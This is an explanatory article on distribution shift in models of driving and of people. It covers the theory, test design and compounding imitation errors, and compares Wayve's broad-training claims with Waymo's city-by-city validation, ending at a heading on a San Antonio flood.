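# Distribution shift: using models of driving and of people in places, periods and populations they were not trained on

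## What distribution shift is and why a good test score can hide it

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it encounters in use. The shift is large for a driving model trained in Boston and used in Singapore, because the junctions and road markings are different and traffic drives on the other side of the road. Naeinian, Hamza and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Cross-City Generalization in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, tested this shift with nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings from the two cities. Their model uses camera images to plan the car's path for the next three seconds. Its error is the average distance in metres between that plan and the path the human driver took. The model trained in Boston had an error of 0.60 m on other Boston recordings and 5.86 m on recordings from Singapore. When they trained and tested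 on a mixture of both cities, which is the usual practice, the error was 0.69 m. The mixed test does not measure how well a model drives in Singapore without training on recordings from there.

The size of the loss depends on the model as well as the cities. In *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026), another planner's error rose from 0.61 m to between 1.06 and 1.32 m when it was moved from Boston to three districts of Singapore.

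Models of people have the same problem. A hospital builds a score that predicts which patients will return within a month, and a second hospital with older patients adopts it. A polling firm fits a model to the people who answer their phones and applies it to everyone else.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

Researchers call the conditions that produced the training data the source, and the conditions of use the target. Each is a joint probability distribution P(x, y), which gives how often an input x occurs with a correct output y. For the driving model, x is the camera images and y is the path a competent driver would take. For the hospital, x is a patient's age, history and test results, and y is whether the patient comes back. Most machine learning research assumes that the source and target are the same distribution. Under that assumption, the error on new examples from the source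 is a fair estimate of the error in use, and the two differ only by chance. Without that assumption, the test error is still a fair estimate of the error on the source, but it may not be one of the error in use.

Any joint distribution splits into two factors, and there are two ways to split it:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x) = P(y) × P(x | y)

P(y | x) is the probability of an output given the input, and P(x | y) is the probability of an input given the output. Each of the three standard kinds of shift is a change in one of these factors.

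In covariate shift, the mix of inputs, P(x), changes while the right output for a given input, P(y | x), stays the same. A fleet that gathered its data in a dry summer meets more rain in November, but the right response to a car braking ahead on a wet road is the same in both seasons. The second hospital has more eighty-year-olds than the first, but eighty-year-olds with the same test results are equally likely to return at both hospitals.

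A little arithmetic shows how much damage this can do on its own. Suppose a model errs on 2% of its decisions on dry days and on 10% on rainy nights. If the test data are 95% dry days and 5% rainy nights, the overall error is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 10% = 2.4%. Move the car to a place where rainy nights make up 40% of the driving, and the error is 0.60 × 2% + 0.40 × 10% = 5.2%. The error has more than doubled and the model is the same one. Its weakness on rainy nights was already there in the first test, where it counted for one twentieth of the score. Anyone who had the two error rates separately, and knew the weather of the new place, could have worked out the 5.2% before the car moved. (Importance weighting applies the same idea to training, by counting each example in proportion to how much more common its kind is in the target.)

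Label shift uses the other way of splitting the distribution: the frequency of the outcomes, P(y), changes, but what each outcome looks like, P(x | y), does not. Outside a school when classes end, a far larger share of the pedestrians at the kerb are about to step into the road than on an average street, but those about to step lean and glance the same way in both places. The same shift can happen in a winter influenza epidemic. Suppose 80% of people with influenza have a certain cough, as do 10% of people without influenza. When 5% of patients have influenza, a coughing patient has it with probability 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.095), about 30%. When 30% of patients have it, the probability rises to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.07), about 77%. A model fitted in the quiet season still gives 30%. It is easy to correct if the two cough rates have not changed, because Bayes' rule then gives the new probabilities from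 the new frequency alone.

In concept shift, the right output for the same input changes, and reweighting the training examples is no longer a shortcut. A right turn in Boston is tight and follows the kerb, but in Singapore, where traffic keeps left, it is wide and crosses the oncoming lane. A model that makes the Boston turn perfectly will get every right turn in Singapore wrong, and giving some Boston examples more weight cannot help because they all show the same turn. Similarly, a voter of a given age, town and income may give opposite answers to the same question about a party before and after a scandal.

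Whether a change counts as concept shift depends partly on what the model receives as input. If the driving model receives the country's name along with the images, a Singapore junction becomes a new input with its own correct output. The rule linking inputs to outputs has then not changed, and the Boston data contained no inputs of that kind. Camera images already carry some of this information, such as signs, lane markings and the side of the road other cars use. One model trained on data from both cities achieved 0.69 m across the two, so a network can learn a single rule that serves both, although Boston data alone are not enough to determine it.

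### Inputs the source never had

The support of a distribution is the set of inputs with nonzero probability. When the target contains inputs outside the source's support, the model has to extrapolate. For example, snow is outside the support for a driving model trained in Singapore, and children are outside the support for a hospital risk score fitted to adults.

This can look like covariate shift, since the right output for a snowy road may well be the same everywhere. But the remedy for covariate shift, which is to weight the source examples, fails if the source has no snowy examples to weight. Theory does not solve this problem either. Kouw and Loog (2019), in *A review of domain adaptation without target labels*, describe one guarantee that holds only if the error is small in the part of the target where the source is uninformative, which is the very thing in doubt.

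For camera images, support has to be interpreted loosely, because no exact image occurs twice. A new image is supported if the source data contains images similar enough for the learned rule to still work. How similar they must be depends on the model, and one usually finds out by testing.

### A ceiling on the error in the target

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, worked out how far the error can rise between source and target, and much of the later theory builds on their result. It concerns classifiers with two possible outputs, say "brake" and "do not brake", and it holds for every rule in whatever family of rules the learner is choosing from:

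target error ≤ source error + ½ × divergence + λ

The source error is the ordinary test error. In the weather example, it is 2.4% if we treat each decision as a choice to brake or not.

The divergence is computed from the inputs alone, without the correct outputs. Any two rules in the family disagree on some share of source inputs and some share of target inputs. Half the divergence is the largest gap between those two shares across all pairs of rules. If one pair disagrees on 3% of source inputs and 18% of target inputs, half the divergence is at least 15 percentage points. In the weather example, half the divergence is at most 35 points, because the share of rainy nights rose by 35 points. It reaches 35 if the family contains two rules that agree on every dry day and disagree on every rainy night.

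The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of source error and target error that any single rule in the family achieves. The model in the weather example has a sum of 2.4% + 5.2% = 7.6%, so λ is at most 7.6%.

The three terms add up to a ceiling of 2.4% + 35% + 7.6% = 45%, against a true error of 5.2%. The ceiling is so loose because it must cover every rule in the family, including one that is right on all dry days and wrong on all rainy nights. That rule's error would go from 5% to 40%. Ben-David and colleagues did not offer their bound as a forecast either. They tested the theory on Amazon reviews by training a classifier to tell praise from complaint in one department and applying it to clothing. With books or DVDs as the source, the divergence term alone was well above one half, so the bound allowed an error worse than tossing a coin. The ordering did hold up, since the more distant departments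 gave higher errors on clothing.

The proof compares the model, h, with the best joint rule, g. Wherever h errs in the target, either g also errs or the two disagree, so h's target error is at most g's target error plus the rate at which they disagree in the target. By the definition of divergence, that rate exceeds their disagreement rate in the source by at most half the divergence. In the source, they can disagree only where at least one of them errs, so their disagreement rate there is at most the sum of their source errors. Together, these inequalities show that h's target error is at most its source error plus half the divergence plus λ, where λ is the sum of g's source and target errors.

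Unlabelled data are enough to estimate the divergence. One trains a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs and looks at its mistakes. If it errs half the time on each, the estimate is 2 × (1 − 0.5 − 0.5) = 0. If it errs on only a tenth of each, the estimate is 2 × (1 − 0.1 − 0.1) = 1.6, out of a possible 2. (This gives a somewhat simpler quantity that is never larger than the divergence in the theorem, and the published theorem adds an allowance for sampling error.)

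No such trick exists for λ, because one of its two terms is a rule's error in the target, and measuring that error requires correct outputs from the target. Ben-David and colleagues remark that someone with enough labelled target data to estimate λ well would not need to carry a classifier over from the source. They treated λ as negligible for the reviews, because the same words express praise whatever the product.

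The same assumption would be badly wrong for a change to left-hand traffic. If the model must output "tight turn" or "wide turn" for a car turning right, and the images of junctions are identical in both cities, then every rule is wrong in one city exactly where it is right in the other. The two errors always sum to 100%, so λ is 1 and the bound is uninformative. The divergence is zero because the inputs have not changed, so a team that monitored only the unlabelled images would not detect the problem. Kouw and Loog (2018), in *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning*, conclude that when the joint error is too large, a classifier trained in the source can never be approximately correct in the target.

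A popular group of methods reduces the divergence by training a network until its internal features for source and target inputs look alike, but this can increase λ. *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) cites one such network, in which the best joint error was much higher on the aligned features than on those of an ordinary pretrained network.

The bound also does not account for the direction of transfer, since the divergence and λ are the same whichever city is the source. Naeinian and colleagues found a strong asymmetry, as the error rose only from 0.87 m to 1.11 m when the same design was trained in Singapore and tested in Boston. Their errors are distances, so the theorem does not strictly apply to them, but the contrast illustrates that an upper limit on the loss gives little information about the actual loss.

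### Random splits and held-out places

Theory cannot give this number, so it has to come from a test, and what the test measures depends on how its makers divided the data. In a random split, they shuffle all the data together and keep perhaps a fifth for testing. A test scene then closely resembles scenes in the training set, such as the same junction an hour earlier. Naeinian and colleagues say that scores on such mixed data mainly reflect interpolation within a known distribution. *Shift & Drift* (Canevaro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) adds that a planner can do well on such a test by fitting particular maps and local traffic habits, and that the score cannot distinguish this from a general ability to drive.

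When a whole city is held out for testing, the model can't score well there by relying on what it has fitted about particular streets in the training cities. The score therefore measures how well the model transfers to a new city.

The same distinction applies to models of people. If ten hospitals pool their records and the patients are split at random, every hospital's coding habits, equipment and referral patterns appear in both the training and test sets, so the result describes how the model will do at those ten. Leaving one hospital out of training and testing on it gives a better estimate of how the model would do at an eleventh. A random split is even more misleading when the records span several years, because the model can train on data from 2021 and 2023 and then be tested on 2022. In use, the model never has later years to learn from, so a fair test trains it on records up to some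 date and tests it on those that came after.

A random split is a good test for an operator who will stay in the same cities and keep collecting data there, but it misleads anyone who reads its result as a claim about a new place. Testing on a held-out city has limits too. A good score in a new city during the same dry months is no evidence about how the model performs in rain. The sample size for a claim about new cities is the number of cities. nuScenes covers two, so however many recordings it holds, it offers one transfer in each direction, and those two transfers gave very different results.

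### When a model's own errors change what it meets

All the errors given in metres above come from open-loop tests, in which testers feed the model recorded images and compare its plan with what the human driver did next. The next image is always the recorded one, whatever the model plans. In a closed-loop test, the model's plan moves the car, and the next image depends on where the car ended up. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) describes the closed-loop test as the more faithful measure of driving, because every scene a driver meets follows from what the driver did before, including any mistakes. It also notes that, for safety reasons, closed-loop tests can only be run in simulation.

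Most driving models learn by imitating people, and people keep their cars near the middle of the lane, so the training data has very few frames in which the car points four degrees towards the kerb. If the model makes a small error and the car drifts slightly off line, the next image is a little unlike anything in the training data. The next error therefore tends to be larger, which carries the car further out. The model's own driving has then caused a distribution shift, even though the city and weather haven't changed.

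*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows how fast a model's mistakes can compound. Suppose a model errs on one decision in a thousand in the situations a human driver reaches. Over a hundred decisions, it would make 0.1 mistakes on average if mistakes did not affect later decisions. In the worst case, the first mistake puts the car somewhere the training data do not cover, and every later decision is also wrong. A mistake on the first decision then means a hundred mistakes in total, and one on the second means ninety-nine, so the expected total is about five. The general upper bound for T decisions and an error rate of ε is T²ε, which is ten in this example and quadruples when the drive is twice as long.

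How close a real car comes to that ceiling depends on whether it can recover from a mistake. Ross and colleagues proposed a training method called DAgger (dataset aggregation), in which the model drives, an expert supplies the right action for each situation the model reaches, and the model trains again on the enlarged data. Suppose this lowers the error rate to one in a thousand in the situations the model reaches, and a wrong action leads to at most three mistakes before an expert who took the wheel would have recovered. The ceiling is then 3 × 100 × 0.001 = 0.3 mistakes and grows only in proportion to the length of the drive. If the expert could not recover either, the method does not help. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that without further assumptions no algorithm can avoid the quadratic growth, even one that can consult the expert while it learns.

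Recent driving models show the effect at ordinary junctions. Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *LaWanle*, tested six leading models on turns. On NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores a four-second plan made from one recorded frame, the four models with a score succeeded on 86 to 95% of the turn samples. In three simulators where the model did the steering, the six models passed 36% of the turns on average, and the best result was 68%, even though the pass rule was more lenient than NAVSIM's. The recorded human drives passed 88 to 100%.

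They then looked for where the drives went wrong. When the car was placed where the human driver had been, one model's plan strayed outside a one-metre corridor around the human path on 2 to 3% of frames inside a junction. When the model drove on from its own positions, that rose to 12%. Turning the car by four degrees at the entry to a junction made a model fail between a fifth and a third of the turns it otherwise passed, while shifting it sideways by five centimetres caused a failure in 1 run in 176. Rotating each plan to cancel the car's heading error, typically by less than two degrees, corrected 36 of 71 failed turns, while rotating by the same amount in a random direction corrected 3. On straight roads most of the models steered a drifting car back into line, so errors do not always compound, but junctions leave less room for recovery.

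The fix they tried also fits this explanation. They took an open-source model designed only for lane keeping and trained it further, first on recorded drives and then with DAgger, which trains a model on situations its own driving has led to. The model's pass rate on turns in one simulator rose from 19% to 51% after training on the recordings, and to 76% after DAgger.

How well an open-loop score predicts a closed-loop one depends on what the open-loop score measures. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collects published results and compares them with the Driving Score, a closed-loop measure that multiplies the share of the route completed by penalties for infractions. Across seven models, the distance between planned and human path had a rank correlation of −0.36 with the Driving Score, too weak to distinguish from chance. NAVSIM's composite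 score, which also counts collisions, leaving the road and lack of progress, had a correlation of 0.90 across eight models. This is compatible with the results on turns, because a score can rank models in roughly the right order and still make all of them look far better than they are. The rankings also differ in places. For example, a very cautious model came third on NAVSIM but fifth in closed loop, where driving too slowly carries a penalty.

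(Papers differ on what to call NAVSIM. Naeinian and colleagues count it as closed-loop and Wang and colleagues as open-loop. The recorded traffic does not react, and the model never receives an image that its own plan produced, so "open-loop" is the better description.)

*DriveE2E* (2025) gives some support to open-loop tests on hard and varied scenes, where the model with the largest path error also drove worst, but it still treats closed-loop testing as essential. Open-loop and closed-loop results can also move in opposite directions. In *To Route or to Adapt?*, Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a planner on three cities at a time from the nuPlan driving dataset and tested it on the city left out. Its planned paths strayed less to the side in every held-out city, which on its own would have looked like better transfer, but its closed-loop driving got worse.

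### Simulators and the operational design domain

A simulator is a program that generates the situations in which a model is trained or tested and determines how they respond to the model's actions. Some simulators, such as CARLA, draw an artificial town with a game engine, and others rebuild scenes from recorded drives. Rebuilt scenes can make a model look safer than it is. Canevaro and colleagues point out that a car that leaves the recorded path may enter space that was hidden from the original sensors, where the simulator shows empty road even if a cyclist was there.

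An operational design domain is a developer's statement of the roads, weather, speeds and times in which an automated vehicle is meant to drive. It limits in advance the conditions the vehicle must handle, so a developer whose vehicles don't drive in snow need not show that they can. But the statement doesn't fix how often each condition occurs, so the share of rainy nights can rise from 5% to 40% without the vehicle leaving its domain.

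## The view that broad training carries over to new places

One response to the failure in Singapore is to train on many more cities, until a new city contains little the model cannot handle. Wayve, a London company founded in 2017 that licenses driving software to car makers, has built its business on this idea. Its model is end-to-end, meaning a single neural network turns sensor readings into the car's movements.

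Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, argued for this view in a Sequoia Capital podcast interview, *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*. He said that every drive contains something new. That day, for example, a road worker was rolling out some sort of carpet at a pedestrian crossing, and the car had to judge whether it could pass without giving way. No training set will contain every such scene. Fortune (2026) reported that he made the same point against systems in which programmers try to write a rule for every scenario. If he is right, a car must handle scenes unlike those in its training data to be safe even in its home city, and that ability is much of what it needs elsewhere.

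### Why variety should help

A model learns whatever predicts the right output in its training data, including links that hold only by accident. Suppose a model can use only one of two clues to predict whether the car ahead is about to stop. Brake lights give the right answer 90% of the time in every city. Yellow paint on the kerb gives the right answer 95% of the time in one city, where it marks loading bays, and 50% of the time everywhere else. A model trained only in that city will rely on the paint. If the training data also covers nine other cities, the paint is right only (95 + 9 × 50) / 10 = 54.5% of the time, so the model will rely on brake lights instead. In an eleventh city, where the paint is again right 50% of the time, the model trained in one city will be right 50% of the time and the model trained in ten will be right 90% of the time.

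Variety in cameras helps in the same way. A model trained on recordings from a single camera can learn that a brake light is one particular shade of red. If the recordings come from twenty cameras with different colour balance, the model learns what brake lights have in common, such as coming in pairs and brightening together.

But training in many cities only stops a model from relying on a pattern if the pattern differs between those cities. If all ten cities drive on the left, the model can't learn from the data whether the rule is "keep left" or "keep to the side the other cars are using". A large network may also keep the paint rule for the one city where it works, if it can recognise that city from other clues. This would raise its average over the ten cities from 90% to 90.5%, so training slightly favours the more complicated rule, and we can't tell from the score what the model will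 do in an eleventh city. A model can't work out some local rules from other places at all. For example, most of the United States allows a right turn on a red light after a stop, but New York City forbids it unless a sign permits it.

### How self-supervised pretraining works

Variety is expensive if every recording must come with the right output. A dash-cam video from an unfamiliar city shows the road, but usually not the steering or the pedals. Self-supervised pretraining can still use it, because the video itself supplies the answers:

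1. A program takes a clip and hides part of it, such as a patch of the image or the next half second.
2. The network receives the rest and outputs a guess at the hidden part. (In some methods it guesses a compressed description of that part instead of the pixels.)
3. The program compares the guess with the real recording and computes an error.
4. It adjusts the network's weights slightly to reduce the error, then repeats the process on millions of other clips.
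5. Developers keep the layers that turn images into internal features, add new layers that output a path, and train on a smaller set of recordings that include what the human driver did.

To predict where a cyclist will be in half a second, the network needs some estimate of the cyclist's distance, direction and speed. Those quantities matter in the same way in every city, and kerb paint helps little in estimating them. Proponents hope that the final step can then build on features that already hold across places, and so need fewer labelled examples.

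One weakness is that the error in step 3 is measured across pixels, regardless of danger. In an image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, a distant child 20 pixels tall and 8 wide covers 0.016% of the picture, so a network can predict almost the whole scene correctly and leave out the child. The last step can also reintroduce local habits, since it imitates drivers from particular places. Independent researchers have tested pretrained models in held-out cities, though on far smaller datasets than Wayve's.

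Kendall told Sequoia Capital that Wayve's first predictive model of this kind, in 2018, had 100,000 parameters and simulated a 30-by-3-pixel picture of the road. Its successor, GAIA, generates video from several cameras at once. He credits this training with cautious behaviour that nobody programmed, such as creeping forward at a blocked junction until the car can see, or slowing down in fog. These are his observations from rides, not measurements. Some of the training video comes from Asda, Ocado and DPD delivery vans, according to *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world*, a profile in the engineering magazine Ingenia.

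### How much local data Wayve needed

Every figure on Wayve's moves between countries comes from Wayve. The company began driving in the United States in late October 2024. Its press release in Automotive World, *Wayve demonstrates generalizable AI driving in the US*, says it needed 500 hours of American data, collected over eight weeks, to approach its British performance. EV Magazine's *Wayve Generalizable AI* adds that the first drives, with no American data, went much worse. For Japan, UKTN's *Wayve brings embodied AI driving to Japan* (2025) repeats the company's statement that the car completed its first drives on the first day, and the trade site EVMagz reports later gains.

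| Place | Local training data | Result claimed by Wayve |
|---|---|---|
| United States | none | the starting point for the next three rows |
| United States | 100 hours | 5 times better |
| United States | 500 hours | 40 times better, close to the UK level |
| Germany | none | 3 times better than the first US drives |
| Japan, after one month | 1% | twice as good as at first |
| Japan, within three months | 2% | up to 275% better |

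None of these accounts defines "better". If the American figures all use the same measure, the model was at least 40 times worse on arrival than after 500 hours of local data. That suggests the model adapts quickly, but it counts against the idea that the British model could already drive in America. If the German figure uses that measure too, the model's first drives in Germany were still about 13 times worse (40 / 3) than its American drives after those 500 hours.

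The German result is the best evidence in the table for variety, because the model had no German data and did better than it had in the last country that was new to it. However, part of the gain could simply be because Germans drive on the right, as Americans do, and the model had already practised that. Wayve also reported that training on British, American and German data together improved performance in all three countries more than training on local data alone. It did not say whether the total amount of data stayed the same, so the benefit may come from more data as well as more countries.

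The Japanese percentages are also hard to interpret because even 1% may be a large amount of video. Ingenia puts Wayve's training data at tens of petabytes. If the 1% is a share of that, it comes to at least 100 terabytes.

### The worldwide road tests

In 2025 Wayve took one model to 90 cities in 90 days, across Europe, North America and Asia, without retraining it for any city. *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025) reports over 10,000 hours of supervised driving, half of it in dense urban areas, on roads including stormy highways in Montana and narrow backstreets in Yokohama. The number of cities answers one complaint about academic tests, that two cities are far too small a sample.

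Only some of the 90 cities were truly new. Wayve's test fleet had never run the system in 62% of the 90. Wayve had sparse data from car makers or other outside fleets for 47% of the 90, and no data at all for 14%, or about 13 cities. Those 13 are tests of zero-shot transfer in the strict sense, with no training data from the target city.

By February 2026 Wayve's total had passed 500 cities, according to an announcement republished by Zenzic (2026), a British body that promotes self-driving transport. In the announcement, Wayve uses "zero-shot" to mean that it did no fine-tuning for a city before driving there. A city can meet that definition even if the general training set already contains recordings from its streets, and the announcement does not include the number of cities without such recordings.

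What counted as success is also unclear. The written account of the 90 cities has no pass mark, supervisor intervention rate, list of failures or explanation of how Wayve chose the routes. The closest thing to a criterion is the ideal drive Kendall described to Ingenia, a three-hour trip from Wayve's office in Sunnyvale to San Francisco and back on which the human never has to act. A company could report driving in 500 cities whether its supervisors intervened once per city or five hundred times.

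### Waabi's new truck

Waabi, a developer of self-driving trucks, trained its system to drive a Peterbilt 579 and then installed it in a Volvo VNL Autonomous, which has different sensors, controls and dimensions. According to Waabi (2026), the system received no fine-tuning and no real or simulated training data from the Volvo, yet drove on highways and complex city streets without human intervention "since the very first mile".

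This is a considerable shift, because cameras in new positions change the images and a truck with different steering or brakes responds differently to the same command. For comparison, Wayve reported an eightfold improvement from 100 hours of data on a new vehicle, which suggests that its model still needed considerable training when it was first moved to that vehicle.

Waabi's evidence is weaker than its wording suggests. The only outcome it reports is that the system drove "without human intervention", which could describe ten miles or ten thousand. It published no mileage, routes, weather or comparison with the Peterbilt on the same roads. Waabi also did not say that the roads were new to the system, so the result is about a new truck and gives little information about new places.

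### Maps, training data and safety checks

Companies often present three separate claims as one. The first is that a car can drive without a high-definition map, a detailed record of an area's lanes, kerbs and signals that a developer prepares in advance. The second is that the car can drive in an area without training data from there. The third is that it needs no local safety checks before it carries people without a supervisor.

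Wayve makes a good case that its cars drive without detailed maps. The company says that none of its road tests used them, and independent reporters have ridden in its cars in London. But a model without a map of a city may still have trained there for years. Wayve has tested in London since 2018, so its cars there rely on a great deal of local data.

The evidence on driving without local data comes from the 13 cities and the first drives in new countries. The cars could evidently drive in those places under supervision. How well they drove is unknown, but the company's own figures for the United States show a large initial drop in performance.

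Wayve has offered no evidence that local checks are unnecessary, and Kendall doesn't ask the public to do without a safety case, the documented argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. He told Sequoia Capital that developers cannot simply add data and hope that errors disappear. What he rejects, in the announcement that Zenzic republished, is the idea that self-driving can spread through city-by-city robotaxi launches alone. (Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, prepares and checks each city separately.)

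### The supervised service in London

Uber and Wayve began carrying paying passengers in London on 3 September 2026. Wayve (2026) announced that the cars, electric Ford Mustang Mach-Es, would go anywhere in the city except its airports. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *Uber and Wayve begin supervised autonomous rides in London* that the transport authority approved up to 15 vehicles for one year.

Each car has a licensed driver behind the wheel. Popa (2026) explains in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that the companies chose a legal route that requires a driver and makes that driver responsible for the whole journey. A separate permit scheme has allowed trials without a driver since 15 May, but no operator in London had finished the scheme's first stage by 4 September. The driver's presence alone is therefore not evidence that the software needs one.

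Interventions by safety drivers are better evidence. During a demonstration for the news agency AFP two days before the launch, a supervisor briefly took over at a junction near Big Ben, according to the AFP report carried by The Straits Times as *Uber, Wayve launch London's first robotaxi service*. UA.News' *Uber launches Britain's first autonomous taxi service in London*, which retells a report by the magazine Autocar, describes a car in Whitehall that stopped behind a parked vehicle because it mistook it for the end of a queue. The safety driver had to steer round it. Two incidents are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that ordinary scenes still cause trouble in the city Wayve knows best.

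The main objection to this evidence is that supervised driving shows competence but reveals very little about rare failures. If an event does not happen in n hours, the usual 95% upper limit on its rate is about 3/n per hour. If the 15 London cars each drove ten hours a day for a year, about 55,000 hours, without a serious collision, the true rate could still be as high as one per 18,000 hours. That is one in fifty years for someone who drives an hour a day, and most people would want a robotaxi to do better. The limit for unsupervised driving would be higher still, because the supervisor will have prevented some collisions.

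Wayve plans to gather the missing evidence through supervised rides. Kaity Fischer, an executive at the company, told CNN that these rides let it build a safety case and a track record before it removes the drivers, and that it has no strict timetable for doing so (Ziady, in *Uber and Wayve team up to launch driverless cars in London*). This approach is reasonable if the company analyses every intervention. Interventions are much more common than collisions, so they provide useful evidence sooner, and engineers can replay each one in a simulator to estimate what would have happened if the supervisor had not intervened. However, the estimate depends on the simulator's accuracy, and supervisors may miss some errors.

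The broader view is supported only if the low failure rate carries over to new cities along with the driving skill. A service in London, Wayve's home city, cannot test that because its safety case also comes from London.

### Figures that would settle it

Wayve may already have the data to answer the question about skill. If it spread its 10,000 hours evenly, at 111 per city, it drove about 1,400 hours in the 13 cities without prior data and about 3,800 in the 34 or so where its fleet had driven before. Suppose supervisors intervened once every ten hours in the familiar cities, or 380 times. The new cities would have about 140 interventions at the same rate and 280 at twice that rate, a difference that chance alone would rarely produce.

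A fair comparison would require Wayve to publish its definition of an intervention, count every intervention, choose the routes before the model drives them, and compare roads of similar difficulty. Wayve would also need to list the hours of training data from each city. A similar intervention rate in both groups would strongly support broad training, while a rate several times higher in the new cities would mean that local data still matters.

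Testing for rare failures takes longer. After driverless services have run in several cities, a company could publish a forecast of the serious collision rate in the next city before opening there, and then report the actual rate over enough hours to check the forecast.

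## The view that each new place must be bounded and checked

A developer can also choose the target conditions by writing down the roads, speeds, hours and weather in which it has tested its vehicles, keeping them within those limits, and widening the limits only after further tests. Waymo, the leading American example, was providing more than 450,000 driverless trips a week in four states by January 2026, according to its *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), a filing with California's utilities commission.

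The earlier weather example shows why this can work. The model's error was 5.2% in a place with many rainy nights. An operator who parks the cars on those nights brings it down to 2%, the rate on dry days. The model hasn't changed, but the cars now drive only in conditions where the dry-day test result still holds, so nobody has to guess how the model will behave in unfamiliar ones.

Widening the limits in small steps makes failures easier to explain. If a company enters a new city with a familiar vehicle, on familiar types of road and in dry weather, and the cars start making mistakes, something about the city is probably the cause. Small steps also limit the damage. Suppose a flaw causes one serious mistake every 5,000 hours of driving. Sixty cars each driving ten hours a day would reveal it after about eight days, and the company could stop and fix it. Four thousand cars would make the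 same mistake eight times a day.

Stated limits also give a regulator something to check and to withdraw if the checks turn out badly. Wayve's poor first results in the United States are a good reason to test a car in a new country before removing the driver.

### What Waymo's domain covers

The operational design domain in Waymo's filing, which California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approved in November 2025, includes every type of road a taxi might use, from freeways to driveways, at all speed limits and hours, and in all rain and fog. It excludes driverless operation when snow or ice is widespread on the road, and all places outside the areas marked on two maps.

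Within that domain, Waymo sets narrower limits. It can restrict some or all of its cars at certain hours, around certain road features or in certain weather, and it can change these restrictions. If a car meets conditions outside its limits, the system should bring it to a "minimal risk condition", which often means pulling over somewhere safe.

Limits on place are easier to enforce than limits on conditions, because a route planner can reject any trip that leaves the map, but a road that is dry when a trip begins may be under water ten minutes later. Heavy rain is within the approved domain, so in a storm only the working limits and the driving software keep a car out of a flood.

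### How Waymo prepares a city

Like Wayve, Waymo believes most driving skill carries over to new places, and it describes its system as highly transferable in its filing. But Waymo still completes a validation process in every new area before a car drives there without a person at the wheel.

The work starts with detailed 3D maps that record features such as road type. Staff then drive the cars by hand, and later sit behind the wheel while the software drives. Hunt (2026) reported that manual tests in Philadelphia began in summer 2025 and supervised autonomous driving in December. Engineers meanwhile use closed courses and simulation for situations too rare or dangerous to wait for on public roads. Driverless tests come next, then rides for a limited group of people, and finally a service open to everyone. In San Antonio, a limited service began in February 2026 and opened to all riders in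 October, after a long interruption caused by the floods.

Waymo takes similar steps when it adds a new kind of weather. By October 2025, when it published *Creating an all-weather Driver*, the company had driven tens of thousands of miles in snow, in places such as upstate New York and Michigan's Upper Peninsula. It used the recordings to train its software to distinguish snow, slush, ice and ordinary road surface. When a car detects poor grip, it adjusts its speed, acceleration and braking, and it can share its measurements with the other cars in the city. On closed courses, engineers make the car lose traction on ice, which they could not responsibly do in traffic. They simulate events such as the exceptional snowfall in New Orleans the previous winter. Finally, Waymo sets rules on when cars may operate, depending on local conditions.

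Waymo did not publish a pass mark for any of these steps or say how many times its drivers intervened. The mileage alone can't establish safety. By the same rule of thumb that gave the limit for London, even 90,000 miles in snow without a serious collision would be compatible with a true rate as high as one per 30,000 miles. Much of the evidence therefore has to come from the closed course and the simulator, and how far the simulator can be trusted is a separate question.

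During the winter of 2025–26, Waymo tested in snow in six locations. Hunt describes a lightly dusted and freshly ploughed street in Philadelphia, and harder conditions in New York, Denver and Detroit. A Waymo representative told her that the company was learning how each city responds to snow, through road maintenance, closures and changes to public transport. This is a strong argument for local checks, because the same snowfall can leave two cities with very different roads if only one ploughs its side streets. A model that has learned to drive on snow still has to handle each city's response to it, and the operator needs to know where a passenger can get out when a snowbank covers the kerb.

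### Denver before its first winter of service

*No-mo drivers* (Metzger, 2026) reported in July 2026 that driverless rides in Denver were a few weeks away, ten months after Waymo had arrived in the city. The public service began on 1 September. *Waymo will offer public rides in Denver starting Tuesday* (Prentzel, 2026) reported that it would open first to selected riders, with dozens of cars in an area of 60 square miles. City officials later put the area at 50 square miles and the fleet at 60 cars. The cars are Ojais, Waymo's newest model, which have 13 cameras, radar, and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. They also have better equipment for cleaning snow off the sensors.

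The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* noted that Waymo was still testing its vehicles in snow in late November. Waymo had therefore opened Denver to the public before finishing that work. The method allows this, since a company can offer service in the conditions it has checked and withhold it in the rest. But excluding snow matters more in Denver than it would in Phoenix. If Waymo excludes snow-covered roads in Denver as it does in California, the service will stop on some winter days, and somebody must decide each time whether the cars can finish their trips before the snow settles.

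The first months also brought problems unrelated to snow. Denver7's *State law leaves Denver with little control over driverless cars* covers a briefing in which city officials described a Waymo car that drove into a farmers' market because its software mistook a road closure sign that had moved for the edge of the road. Others drove into paving work, including wet asphalt. A police lieutenant counted four minor crashes, none of them Waymo's fault. These incidents are small, but a map of the city can't show a market stall or fresh asphalt in advance.

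Who checks the boundary differs by state. In Colorado, Waymo ticked a box to certify that its technology was safe, and no public official reviewed the claim. Denver has no power to regulate the cars. When a company draws and certifies its own boundary, outsiders have little way of knowing whether it is a good one. In California, the DMV approves the domain. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes the rules that strengthened the department's oversight and enforcement in April 2026.

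### The San Antonio flood and the recall

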